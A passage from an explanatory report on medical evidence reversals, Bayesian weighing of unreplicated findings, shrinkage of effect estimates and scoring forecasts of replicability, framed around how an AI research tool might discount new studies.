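| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 7% | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | 52 | 1% | – | 25% |

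A percentage can mislead when its denominator is wrong. Haslam and colleagues take their 4% as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, but two-thirds of the trials in that calculation tested novel practices and so provide no evidence about those already in use. Prasad and Cifu (2013), in *The reversal of cardiology practices*, err in the other direction when they write that nearly half of medical practices (46%) may be in error. They print 146 out of 363 as 46% when it is 40%, and they apply to all of medicine a figure that covers only practices somebody chose to test. An AI research tool that repeated their claim would badly mislead its readers.

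The share of reversals also depends on how a review treats inconclusive results. Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, repeated the count for the *New England Journal* from 2000 to 2016 and classed 54% of 611 trials of established practice as reversals. Qureshi's analysis seems to divide all 611 into reversals and reaffirmations, with no inconclusive group. If Prasad and colleagues had left out their inconclusive articles, their figure would have been 51%.

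The choice of journal may explain part of the gap between 40% and 24%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that reversals made up 8.6% of original articles in the *New England Journal*, 5.3% in *JAMA* and 4.3% in *The Lancet*. None of the five counts includes trials published after 2019, so they cannot show whether reversals have since become rarer.

### Compression stockings after stroke

People who have had a stroke often develop deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs. For years, hospitals tried to prevent these clots with tight, thigh-length stockings. Herrera-Perez and colleagues trace the idea to German physicians in the late 19th century, who noticed that clots in surface veins disappeared under compression bandages. Stockings came into wide use after a trial published in 2000, and national stroke guidelines recommended them. Most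 of the evidence came from small trials in surgical patients, with little from people who had just had a stroke.

*Effectiveness of thigh-length graduated compression stockings* (Dennis and colleagues, 2009) reported CLOTS 1, a trial of about 2,500 patients who had had a stroke within the past week. Half wore the stockings and half did not. Clots formed in 10.0% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.9 percentage points in favour of going without to 2.9 points in favour of the stockings. Blisters, ulcers and other skin damage affected 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of the others.

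Even at the most favourable end of that interval, the stockings would have prevented about three clots in every 100 patients while damaging the skin of about four. That alone would not have been reason enough to abandon them, because a clot can be much more dangerous than a blister, but the most likely benefit was close to zero.

Dennis and colleagues concluded cautiously that national guidelines might need revision. Philip Bath and Timothy England were firmer in an accompanying editorial, quoted in Healio's *Thigh-length compression stocking did not reduce VTE after stroke* (2009). They advised against using the stockings after stroke and called for urgent checks on their use in other settings. A 2010 Cochrane review also found no support for routine use after stroke. The research group later tested a different device, which squeezes the legs intermittently, in Dennis, Sandercock and colleagues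 (2013), *Effectiveness of intermittent pneumatic compression*.

### How a recency discount protects old mistakes

Suppose an AI research tool had existed in June 2009, and a nurse had asked it whether stroke patients should wear compression stockings. It would have found national guidelines and decades of use in favour of the stockings, and one trial from that month against them. Discounting the trial because it was new, unreplicated or contrary to accepted practice would have pushed the answer towards the stockings.

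A rule that discounts recent findings would favor the mistaken practice in any reversal, because the practice always comes before the trial that overturns it. In the cancer trials that Haslam and colleagues examined, doctors had been using the practice for a median of at least nine years.

Accepted practice can keep its support after a trial contradicts it. *Paracetamol*, a history of the painkiller's reputation, describes negative findings as spreading over years rather than months, and notes that a negative trial alone may not persuade doctors to abandon a treatment. Throughout those years, a tool that judged accepted practice by counting guidelines and citations would find that most favoured the old treatment.

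It would be fairer to judge the practice by the same standards as the trial. In 2009, the choice was between one large trial in stroke patients and guidelines that relied on small trials in a different group. Nobody had replicated the new trial, but the practice had not passed even one good test in stroke patients. Haslam and colleagues suspect such weak support is common in cancer care. They infer from the shortage of systematic reviews that most of the reversed practices had little published research behind them when doctors adopted them.

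Newer studies are still not more reliable in general. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to olaratumab, a drug for a cancer called sarcoma, based on a small phase II trial. Thousands of patients received it. A phase III trial then found no survival benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in or after 2019. Doubting the phase II result would have been sensible because it was a positive finding from a small study, but doubting the phase III result merely because it was new would have kept patients on a drug that did not help them live longer.

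### How well the reversing trials held up

Herrera-Perez and colleagues and Haslam and colleagues checked each tentative reversal against a systematic review or meta-analysis, where one existed.

| Verdict of the review | Three general journals | Three cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the reversal | 209 (50%) | 20 (29%) |
| Refuted it | 19 (5%) | 4 (6%) |
| Inconclusive | 109 (26%) | 3 (4%) |
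| No review found | 78 (19%) | 41 (60%) |
| Total | 415 | 68 |

When reviews reached a clear conclusion, they confirmed 92% of the reversals in general medicine and 83% of those in cancer care, though the cancer figure rests on only 24 trials. The full list of 396 reversals is less certain than these percentages suggest, since no review had confirmed 187 of them and they stayed on the list because nothing had refuted them.

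The confirmations are also less independent than they look, because both teams accepted a review as confirming a trial only if it included that trial. Suppose a trial of 2,000 people finds that a back-pain treatment has no effect, and two later trials of 250 people each find a benefit of 5 points on a 100-point scale. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier, the two later trials together would show a statistically significant benefit. But a review that weighted all three trials by size would find a benefit of only 1 point, which is not significant, and would seem to confirm the reversal. Giving a large trial that much weight is reasonable, but the review's result is not a replication, because it depends mostly on the original trial.

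In the stockings case, Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that the 2010 Cochrane review did not include CLOTS 1. If so, the review's support would be independent, but using it would break their own rule. The note may be a mistake, because they also describe a lack of earlier trials in stroke patients, and it is hard to see what else the review could have relied on. They did not assess the quality of the reviews they used, but they told the journal's referees that 147 of the 209 confirmations came from Cochrane, whose methods are generally rigorous.

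Comparing a first trial with later trials in new patients avoids the problem of shared data. In *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*, Niven, McCormick and colleagues (2018) looked for such replications of trials of 158 intensive-care practices, whether or not doctors already used them, and found completed ones for 63. Of the practices that had shown no benefit in the first trial, 14 again showed none and 4 helped. Of those that had shown a benefit, 11 did so again and 14 proved useless or harmful. Replications disagreed with one another for another 11 practices, several of which had also looked beneficial in the first trial. No practice that looked harmful in its first trial later proved beneficial.

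New findings that a treatment fails therefore seem to hold up better than new findings that it works, at least in intensive care. One reason is the winner's curse, which inflates positive results. So the good record of trials that reverse accepted practice lends little support to the invented back-pain trial, which claims a benefit where older research found almost none. The most similar cases in the intensive-care data are the retested practices that began with a positive result, and fewer than half of those showed a benefit every time.

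### Null results from small trials

A null result may only mean that the trial was too small, and the list of reversals includes some trials like that. In one, the sleeping pill zopiclone did no better than placebo in most comparisons, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that only 16 people were on zopiclone and 12 on placebo. A trial that small would miss most benefits of a realistic size, so its result is very weak evidence against the pill.

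Even a very large trial can have too little power if the outcome is rare. Another entry, a trial of 160,921 women, offered some of them annual mammograms from about the age of 40. After almost 11 years, the screening group had a 17% lower risk of dying from breast cancer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. The width of that interval suggests the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a true reduction of 20%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed it as a reversal because the result was not significant, but the data are compatible with either no benefit or a worthwhile one. CLOTS 1 is much stronger evidence of a reversal because it found harm and its confidence interval excluded a large benefit.

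Later studies sometimes overturn null results. Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, followed 408 trials relevant to family doctors for 12 to 17 years. Later evidence contradicted 35 of them (9%). In 18 cases, a treatment that had seemed to work lost its support, and in the other 17, a treatment that had seemed no better than the alternative proved better. For example, a 2003 trial of 184 children with sore throats found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how soon their pain eased. By 2009, a meta-analysis of eight trials had found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner.

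The 9% is much lower than the reversal rates above because it measures how often a trial's own result was overturned. Ruchon and colleagues also started with trials already screened for quality and relevance, and they counted a trial as stable if nobody had tested its claim again. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a higher replication rate among influential studies than earlier work did, but it has the same limitation, since many of those studies had not been tested again.

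A tool could separate weak reversals from strong ones by checking the confidence interval instead of the trial's stated conclusion. If the interval includes a benefit that patients would care about, the trial has not shown that the practice fails. If the interval excludes any such benefit, the lack of a replication matters much less.

### Which practices get tested, and which trials get published

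Researchers seldom run trials of practices that nobody doubts, so the practices they test are probably weaker than average, and the 24% and 40% figures cannot be used as estimates for all of medicine. However, doctors' confidence in a practice does not guarantee that it works. Prasad and Cifu describe the CAST trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Cardiologists were so sure of the drugs that many thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo, and recruitment was slow. The trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

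Journal editors make a further selection, because a trial that confirms standard care is less newsworthy than one that overturns it and may end up in a less prominent journal. In the *New England Journal* articles that Prasad and colleagues read, 77% of those on new practices favoured the practice, compared with 38% of those on established ones. This gap is more likely to come from the choice of what to test than from new treatments being twice as good as old ones. Companies take forward drugs that have done well in earlier trials, while researchers test old practices that they already doubt.

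If editors prefer surprising null results, some of the reversals in leading journals will be flukes, just as some surprising positive results are. But there could also be a bias against publishing null results. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials go unreported, in which case many reversals never reach a journal. The referees of the 396-reversal paper were also concerned that its definition of "established" might be too loose. Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that documented use could range from occasional to nearly universal, so some of the 396 reversals were of practices that few doctors followed.

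### When both results are right

Some trials contradict accepted practice without showing that the earlier evidence was wrong. Regulators approved the lung cancer drugs erlotinib and gefitinib after evidence of a small improvement in survival, but several later trials found no survival advantage. Further research, which Haslam and colleagues summarise, showed that the drugs worked mainly in patients whose tumours had particular mutations, so a trial's average result depended on how many of these patients it included.

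Trials can also disagree because conditions changed between them. Doctors long prescribed aspirin to prevent first heart attacks, but recent trials suggest that its benefits no longer justify the risk of bleeding. Ruchon and colleagues attribute the shift to a decline in heart disease in the general population, partly because fewer people smoke. When fewer people would otherwise have a heart attack, aspirin prevents fewer of them, but it causes as much bleeding as before. A tool that compares the older and newer trials should therefore report the patients' risk of heart attack in each.

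## How far should one unreplicated result move belief?

In a field where one tested idea in ten is true, a significant result from a small study should raise the probability that an idea is true from 10% to about 40%. A successful replication would then raise it to about 92%, and a failed one would lower it to about 7%. The estimated effect size should also be cut, often by a third or more, and neither adjustment depends on how old the finding is.

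### The probability that a significant finding is true

The first calculation needs the study's power and two other numbers. The prior is the probability that the idea was true before anyone ran the study, and a tool with no other information can use the base rate for it. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study of a false idea comes out significant anyway, by convention 5%. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

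(prior × power) / [prior × power + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, in studies with 30% power. They will get significant results for 30 of the true ideas and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 30 of the 75 significant results, or 40%, are true.

People often misjudge a single result because they ignore the prior. *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (Bird, 2021) describes an experiment in which Harvard medical students were asked about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test that is 95% accurate. Almost half of them thought that a patient who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer is under 2%, and only 11 of the 60 students gave it. A reader makes the same mistake by concluding that a claim is 95% likely to be true because the result is significant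 at the 5% level.

The same formula applies to a replication, with 40% as the new prior. The arithmetic is easier in odds. An idea with a 10% prior starts at 1 to 9. A significant result multiplies the odds by power divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so they become 6 to 9, or 40%. A successful replication with 90% power multiplies those odds by 18, giving 12 to 1, or 92%. A failed one instead divides the 6 to 9 odds by 9.5, which leaves about 7%.

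| Prior | After a significant first study (30% power) | If a replication (90% power) succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 52% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 92% | 7% |
| 50% | 86% | 99% | 39% |

The replication counts for more than the original because it has three times the power. If its power for the true effect were only 65%, as in the SCORE example above, a failed replication would lower belief from 40% to only about 20%.

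When a finding is very unlikely to begin with, even one successful replication is not enough to make it probable. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A barely significant result from a study with 60% power raises the probability that a variant is one of them from 0.01% to 0.12%. One successful replication with 90% power would raise it to 2%, and three would raise it to 87%. The record in genetics was about as bad as this suggests. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently.

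### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting that turns a negative result into a positive one, such as measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. Ioannidis adds it as *u*, the share of would-be negative results that researchers present as positive. If *u* is 10%, the studies in the example give positive results for 37% of true ideas instead of 30%, and for 14.5% of false ones instead of 5%. The probability that a positive finding is true drops from 40% to 22%.

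Other teams' unpublished attempts weaken the evidence in a similar way. If five teams run the same study and readers learn only that at least one got a significant result, the probability that the idea is true is 29%, because five studies of a false idea have a 23% chance of producing at least one such result.

Researchers dispute how pessimistic the model should be. Goodman and Greenland (2007) call Ioannidis's argument partly circular, because the model weakens studies so severely that none can provide more than modest evidence. If bias (*u*) stays at 10% however good the study is, then even a study with perfect power and no chance errors would raise an idea's probability from 10% to only 53%. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probabilities in his essay's examples range from 0.1% to 85%, and that the equations work with any significance threshold. That answers the complaint about the threshold,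 but the limit on how much a study can raise belief remains unless better studies have less bias. They probably do, since a team that has registered its main outcome in advance has less room to choose another. A tool should therefore estimate bias for each study rather than use one figure for a whole field.

The formula also treats a barely significant result the same as a highly significant one, although the second is usually stronger evidence. Its inputs are easy to misread. Error Statistics (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, criticises reports of clinical trials that interpret 80% power as an 80% probability that the treatment works as well as hoped. This is like hearing a fire alarm and concluding that the house is probably fully ablaze, because the alarm would very probably go off if it were.

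Finally, the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. But the concentrated extract from the invented back-pain trial might lower pain by 15 points, 4 points or half a point, and "it works" could describe all three.

### Shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage deals with size directly. It moves an estimate towards what one would have expected without the study, and moves it further when the study is imprecise. If the true effects of similar treatments scatter around zero, the best estimate after seeing one study (the posterior mean) is

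estimate × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

where τ is the spread of the true effects and *s* is the study's standard error. Take an estimate of 0.5 standard deviations, with τ and *s* both 0.2. The multiplier is 0.04 / 0.08, so the estimate shrinks to 0.25.

Now a second study finds an effect of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1. Weighting by one divided by the variance gives 25 to the prior expectation of zero, 25 to the first study and 100 to the second. The weighted average is (25 × 0 + 25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) / 150, or about 0.22. The second study has four times the weight of the first and found an effect less than half as large, but the estimate falls only from 0.25 to 0.22, because the prior had already pulled the first study's 0.5 down to 0.25. A reader who had believed the original 0.5 and then averaged the two studies using the same weights would have dropped to 0.26.

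The back-pain trial reported a benefit of 15 points with a standard error of about 6.5. If the true effects of such supplements have a spread of 5 points, the trial's estimate shrinks to about 6, which is an average over many possible effects. With 235 patients in each group instead of 30, the same 15 points would shrink only to 12. On these assumptions, the extract has a 92% chance of doing some good and a 13% chance of lowering pain by 10 points or more, so whether the claim is "probably true" depends on whether it means any benefit or a large one.

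The hard part is choosing the spread, τ. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns experiments that compare several options and pick the best, estimates τ from the results themselves and shrinks each result towards their common average. This works best when there are many results that plausibly belong in one group. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. If similar supplements help by 3 points on average, a small trial's estimate of 1 point should move up to a little over 2. Shrinkage therefore differs from a blanket discount, and it fits the evidence that modest first estimates rise about as often as they fall.

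### What a typical clinical trial is worth

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated how the true effects of medical treatments are distributed, using the main results of 23,747 trials in Cochrane's database. They divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value, which equals the true effect in units of standard error plus random noise with a variance of 1. They then fitted a mixture of four bell curves to the z-values and subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve to remove the noise.

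The median trial had 13% power to detect the true effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but they calculate it from the benefit they hope to see, and most treatments have a smaller effect. An estimate that was only just significant typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) uses a nearly identical set of trials to help readers interpret a trial's p-value. For a given p-value, it shows how much trials typically exaggerate the effect, the chance that the effect is in the reported direction, and the chance that an exact repeat of the same size would be significant in that direction.

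| P-value | Median exaggeration | Direction correct | Exact repeat significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 times | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 times | 100% | 86% |

The results in the top row missed significance, and they also overestimate the effect. Van Zwet and colleagues consider "winner's curse" something of a misnomer because the overestimation doesn't begin at the 5% significance threshold.

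The back-pain trial has a p-value of about 0.02, so it falls in the second row. An identical trial would have about a 37% chance of reaching significance, so a failure would be only weak evidence against the extract. Applying the 2023 estimates to the original trial's z-value shrinks the 15 points to about 10, compared with 6 under the assumed spread for supplements. The difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison group. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expect some statisticians to object to treating a trial as a random draw from the whole database. They suggest that when specific knowledge about a trial gives reason for pessimism, the general figure can still serve as an upper bound on its chance of success.

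The 95% chance of a correct direction is compatible with the 40% from the probability formula because the two figures come from different models. The 40% assumes that nine ideas in ten have exactly no effect. In the Cochrane model, hardly any effect is exactly zero, and a trial counts as correct if it gets the direction right, even when the effect is too small to matter. The Cochrane figures also assume that the trials are unbiased, and they describe treatments that someone thought worth a trial and a review. They are equally good evidence that most significant trials point the right way and that the benefit is smaller than reported.

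Selective publication is harder to correct. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) worked with 326,060 results from medical abstracts, where non-significant results are conspicuously rare. They used only results well above the significance threshold, assumed that publication above the threshold does not depend on the size of the z-value, and inferred the missing part of the distribution. They applied the method to a 2019 trial of a treatment to clear the bacterium MRSA from patients' bodies, which reported a 30% lower hazard (rate) of infection. After shrinkage, the estimated reduction is about 20%. An ideal repeat of the trial would have a 31% to 33% chance of success, and the effect was at least 90.7% likely to be in the reported direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not cover a team that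 calculates 20 results and reports the largest.

### The argument for a discount, premise by premise

The case for marking down an unreplicated finding has five premises, and they are not equally strong.

1. *Readers would otherwise take the finding at face value.* Some would, particularly if a tool repeats the headline number without comment. Others are sceptical already.
2. *Most ideas that researchers test in the field are false, or have much smaller effects than reported.* This is plausible for searches through thousands of genes and implausible for a large trial of a drug that has already passed two smaller ones.
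3. *One study separates true ideas from false ones only roughly.* The back-pain trial, with 60 patients, does it badly. A trial with 90% power does it three times as well as one with 30%, measured by how far it shifts the odds.
4. *Positive results are more likely than others to reach readers.* There is good evidence for this. In 200 social and behavioural papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* estimates that 2,747 of 3,066 claims (89.6%) were significant. The premise fails for a study whose journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the result.
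5. *Nobody has tested the claim again.* This is true of every unreplicated finding, but it does not lower the probability.

If a finding has a 40% probability of being true, it has a 39% chance of passing a replication with 90% power and a 61% chance of failing. Passing would raise its probability to 92%, and failing would lower it to 7%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 40%, so the original figure already accounts for the possibility of failure. A successful replication would justify a higher probability, but a tool that subtracts something more because no replication has been done will end up with too low an estimate.

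So the conclusion holds for a small study of an unlikely hypothesis in a field where null results go unpublished. A positive result from a well-run trial with 90% power and a 50% prior probability already has a 95% chance of being true before any replication, so the conclusion hardly applies there.

This argument does not depend on the finding's date. Age could still matter indirectly, for instance if newer studies were larger or more often registered in advance, but a tool that can read the sample size and registration does not need to infer them from age. The world may also have changed since an old result was found, which is a reason to doubt that the result applies today but not that it was right at the time.

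A finding that contradicts accepted belief deserves a lower starting point, provided the belief rests on evidence. Suppose the older review of the ordinary extract estimated its benefit at 1 point, with a standard error of 2. If the concentrated form is the same treatment, combining the two results gives about 2 points, so the new trial barely changes the estimate. If concentration changes what the extract does, the review is only a rough guide to the starting point, and the combined estimate is nearer 7. The prior already accounts for the contradiction, so no separate penalty is needed.

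### Years without a replication

The lack of a published replication should usually lower belief in a ten-year-old finding very little, even though a sceptic may reasonably suspect that people tried to replicate it, failed and didn't report it.

Suppose that 20% of findings get a replication attempt, that attempts succeed for 90% of true findings and 5% of false ones, and that journals publish all of the successes but only half of the failures. A true finding then has an 81% chance of having no published replication attempt. That is an 80% chance that nobody tried, plus a 1% chance that an attempt failed by bad luck and went unpublished. For a false finding, the chance is 89.5%, because unpublished failures add 9.5% instead of 1%. These chances are so close that the lack of a published attempt should lower the probability that a finding is true only slightly, for example from 40% to about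 38%.

The result depends mostly on how often researchers attempt replications. If they attempted to replicate 90% of findings, the lack of a reported replication would count against a finding, and the probability would fall to 15%. That rate could apply to a famous, cheap experiment that dozens of laboratories must have tried. In most of the literature, attempts are uncommon. Even among the highly cited medical claims described earlier, 11 of 45 remained largely untested.

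Publication habits matter less, but they can change whether a lack of published replication attempts counts for or against a finding. If journals published every failure and every success, the lack of attempts would carry no information about whether the finding is true. If refutations were easier to publish than confirmations, it would count slightly in the finding's favour. Ioannidis describes how this can happen in fast-moving fields, where a negative result becomes attractive to journals once a rival team has claimed a positive one.

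An unreplicated finding's age should count slightly against it if the finding is old. Nobody has had time to repeat a result from last month, so the lack of a replication is not evidence against it. Twenty years without a replication may justify lowering confidence by a point or two. A rule that discounted new findings but not old unreplicated ones would therefore be backwards.

### How low should the prior be?

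Ioannidis argues for low priors in most of biomedical research. He estimates that a finding from a well-conducted trial with adequate power and an even prior is true about 85% of the time, compared with about one time in four for an underpowered early-phase trial and one in five for a well-powered exploratory study of disease risks. He calculated these figures from assumed priors and assumed amounts of bias, so they do not measure how often findings are actually false.

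The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Medical Nihilism* that we should have little confidence in medical interventions in general. His reasons include widespread bias, the thin theory behind many treatments, and research methods flexible enough to produce the answer a researcher wants. According to Jeremy Howick's 2018 review of the book, the overall argument is Bayesian and starts from a very low prior probability that a treatment is effective.

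A tool needs a number, and the argument supports very different discounts depending on whether "low" means 2% or 30%. The Cochrane estimates fit a milder view, in which most tested treatments have some effect, but a smaller one than hoped. However, the estimates don't settle the matter, because they assume there is no bias, which Stegenga denies.

Bird also accepts low priors, but he uses them to argue that good science can produce results that fail to replicate. In one of his examples, a careful scientist works in a difficult new field where 10% of hypotheses are true, and her tests are 95% accurate. Nearly a third of her positive results are still false, and raising the statistical power of her tests to 100% would hardly help. Colleagues who fail to replicate her work might wrongly think her careless. In *Failed replications only to be expected*, Bird similarly writes that a failed replication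 may reflect bad luck rather than bad science.

Bird's comparison with physics explains why priors differ so much between fields. When physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, it was the only unverified part of a theory that had passed many other tests. They also required a result that chance would produce about once in 3 million tries. The same year, two large trials tested bapineuzumab, an antibody against the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. The theory that plaques cause the symptoms was in dispute, and removing the plaques might not have helped even if the theory was right. A positive result would have been new and surprising to the public, as the Higgs boson was, but it would have had much weaker theoretical support.

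Bird concedes that base rates are not the only cause of failed replications. Base rates cannot explain why effects that do replicate also come out smaller, which points to selection or bias. If low base rates are the main problem, a tool should discount by field and type of hypothesis, and reduce that discount only a little for careful methods. It should instead discount study by study if bias is the main problem, with very little discount for studies that guard against it.

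### Is replication the right test?

In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) objects to treating replication as the main test of a finding. Repeating an experiment closely can rule out random error, but it leaves any systematic error in place. Suppose children do better on a test after hearing a fast piece by Mozart in a major key. A hundred repetitions with the same recording could show that the improvement is real without showing whether Mozart, the tempo or the key caused it. Switching to a different piece doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher must first decide which features of the music matter. Feest thinks scientists learn more by looking for systematic errors than by repeating studies.

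The probability formula can account for this objection. The 92% probability after a successful replication assumes that false claims pass by luck 5% of the time. If half of the false claims had passed the first study because of a flaw that the replication shares, they would usually pass again, and a success would raise the probability from 40% to only 56%. A replication with a different design, run by people who doubt the claim, therefore provides much stronger evidence than a copy. Random error remains important despite Feest's point. For a trial with 60 patients, chance is the first explanation to rule out, and repetition does that well.

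*The Role of Replication Studies in Theory Building* argues that in many areas of psychology, theories are too undeveloped for good replications to be possible, and that aiming for them is misplaced.

Others hold that the quality of evidence should determine how far it moves belief, whether it comes from one study or five. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, reject using base rates to evaluate statistical tests because, they argue, it distracts from the evidence itself. The philosopher John Norton denies that replication has any formal role in inductive logic. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* disputes this, citing cases in which scientists and doctors widely accepted a fact only because it replicated consistently.

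*Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews* (2015) proposes a warning on any pooled result that depends on a single study, but says the conclusion may stand if that study was very well conducted. The trial of compression stockings after stroke, which had about 2,500 patients, would deserve that exception.

The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Mayo and Morey are right that how well a study tests its hypothesis does not depend on how many other hypotheses in its field are true. But someone deciding whether to buy the extract needs to know how likely it is to help, and estimating that requires a prior. A well-designed study still counts for more in that estimate because it has higher power and lower bias.

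### Discounting the same doubt twice

Even a correct discount does harm if someone applies it again. Suppose a tool shrinks an estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 and prints only the second number. A reader who has heard that published effects tend to halve when replicated will halve it again, to 0.125. The readers who know most about the problem therefore end up with an underestimate.

The error can be worse with probabilities. Suppose a reader would give a new finding a 90% probability at face value, and the correct figure is 40%. Correcting 90% to 40% divides the odds by 13.5. If the tool makes this correction and the reader then repeats it on the tool's 40%, the result is about 5%, which is lower than the 7% the finding would deserve if a good replication had already failed.

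Such readers are common. The forecasters in the studies that Rubin compiled already had some discount in mind before any tool advised them.

A tool can also apply the discount twice by itself. It may rank a paper lower for being unreplicated, shrink its estimate, and then describe the shrunken estimate as "preliminary and probably exaggerated". Or it may multiply the 6-point estimate for the extract by a 40% chance that the extract works, and report an expected benefit of 2.4 points. The 6-point estimate is already an average that includes the possibility that the extract does almost nothing, so the multiplication counts that possibility twice.

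Statisticians guard against the opposite mistake, counting the same support twice. When many teams analyse one dataset, an ordinary meta-analysis would treat their results as separate studies and overstate the certainty of the conclusion. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš and Sarafoglou, 2025) presents a method that counts the information in the dataset at most once. Each doubt about a finding should also be counted only once. If a tool shows the published figure next to its own and says what it has corrected for, readers can tell which doubts they still need to account for.

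### Proofs need checking, not repetition

These discounts don't apply to a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. An experiment can mislead because its sample was unusual, which new data can reveal, but a proof has no sample. If each step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, and proving it again would add nothing to its truth. A proof needs checking, which is closer to reproduction than to replication because it means going through the same steps and confirming that they are valid.

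A proof can be accepted for decades and still contain errors that human checkers missed. Mathematicians had relied for decades on the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem held.

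For a new theorem, a tool should check whether anyone has verified the proof, and how. If a computer has verified it, the tool need not discount it for being new. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem as described in words, which a person can settle by reading the formal statement and its definitions.

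## Can people or machines tell which findings will replicate?

People and machines can both predict which findings will replicate, but not well. Groups of researchers correctly predict about two-thirds to three-quarters of replication results. Automated systems did little better than guessing in a public competition in 2025 and showed some skill in 2026. Predictions based on the original study's p-value alone are about as accurate as the researchers' predictions.

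A tool that cannot distinguish strong claims from weak ones can only give every claim its field's base rate of replication. That rate is about 50% in the social and behavioural sciences, so readers would see the same warning on sound and weak studies. If a tool could sort 100 such claims into two halves, one in which 70% replicate and one in which 30% do, it could discount the first half very little and the second heavily.

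### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 will score 0.25, because every answer is off by 0.5. Someone who picks numbers between 0 and 1 at random will score about 0.33.

The score has three parts:

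Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of claims that replicate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do, and the forecaster cannot change it. For resolution and calibration error, claims given the same probability form a group. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, and it measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's replication rate and the probability it was given.

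The table shows four invented forecasters who each judge ten claims, five of which replicate. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 for all of them.

| Forecaster | Five higher-rated claims | Five lower-rated claims | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | All ten get 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Skilled | Get 0.8; 4 replicate | Get 0.2; 1 replicates | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
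| Skilled, overconfident | Get 0.95; 4 replicate | Get 0.05; 1 replicates | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Slightly skilled, very overconfident | Get 0.9; 3 replicate | Get 0.1; 2 replicate | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The last forecaster sorts claims better than chance but scores worse than the one who knows nothing. A tool could recalibrate those forecasts by moving 0.9 down to 0.6 and 0.1 up to 0.4, which would bring the score to 0.24. Recalibration could not lower the score much further, because it does not improve resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't.

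A score of 0.25 is a fair benchmark only where about half of the claims replicate. In a field where 10% do, a forecaster who always answered 0.1 would score 0.09.

### Forecasts by researchers

Researchers have mostly pooled their judgement in two ways. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, and the final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of success. In structured deliberation, each person makes an estimate, reads and discusses the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises their own. The organisers then combine the revised estimates.

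*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled prediction-market and survey forecasts for 103 findings from four earlier projects. If a market price above 0.5 counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for simple surveys of the same people. The markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points.

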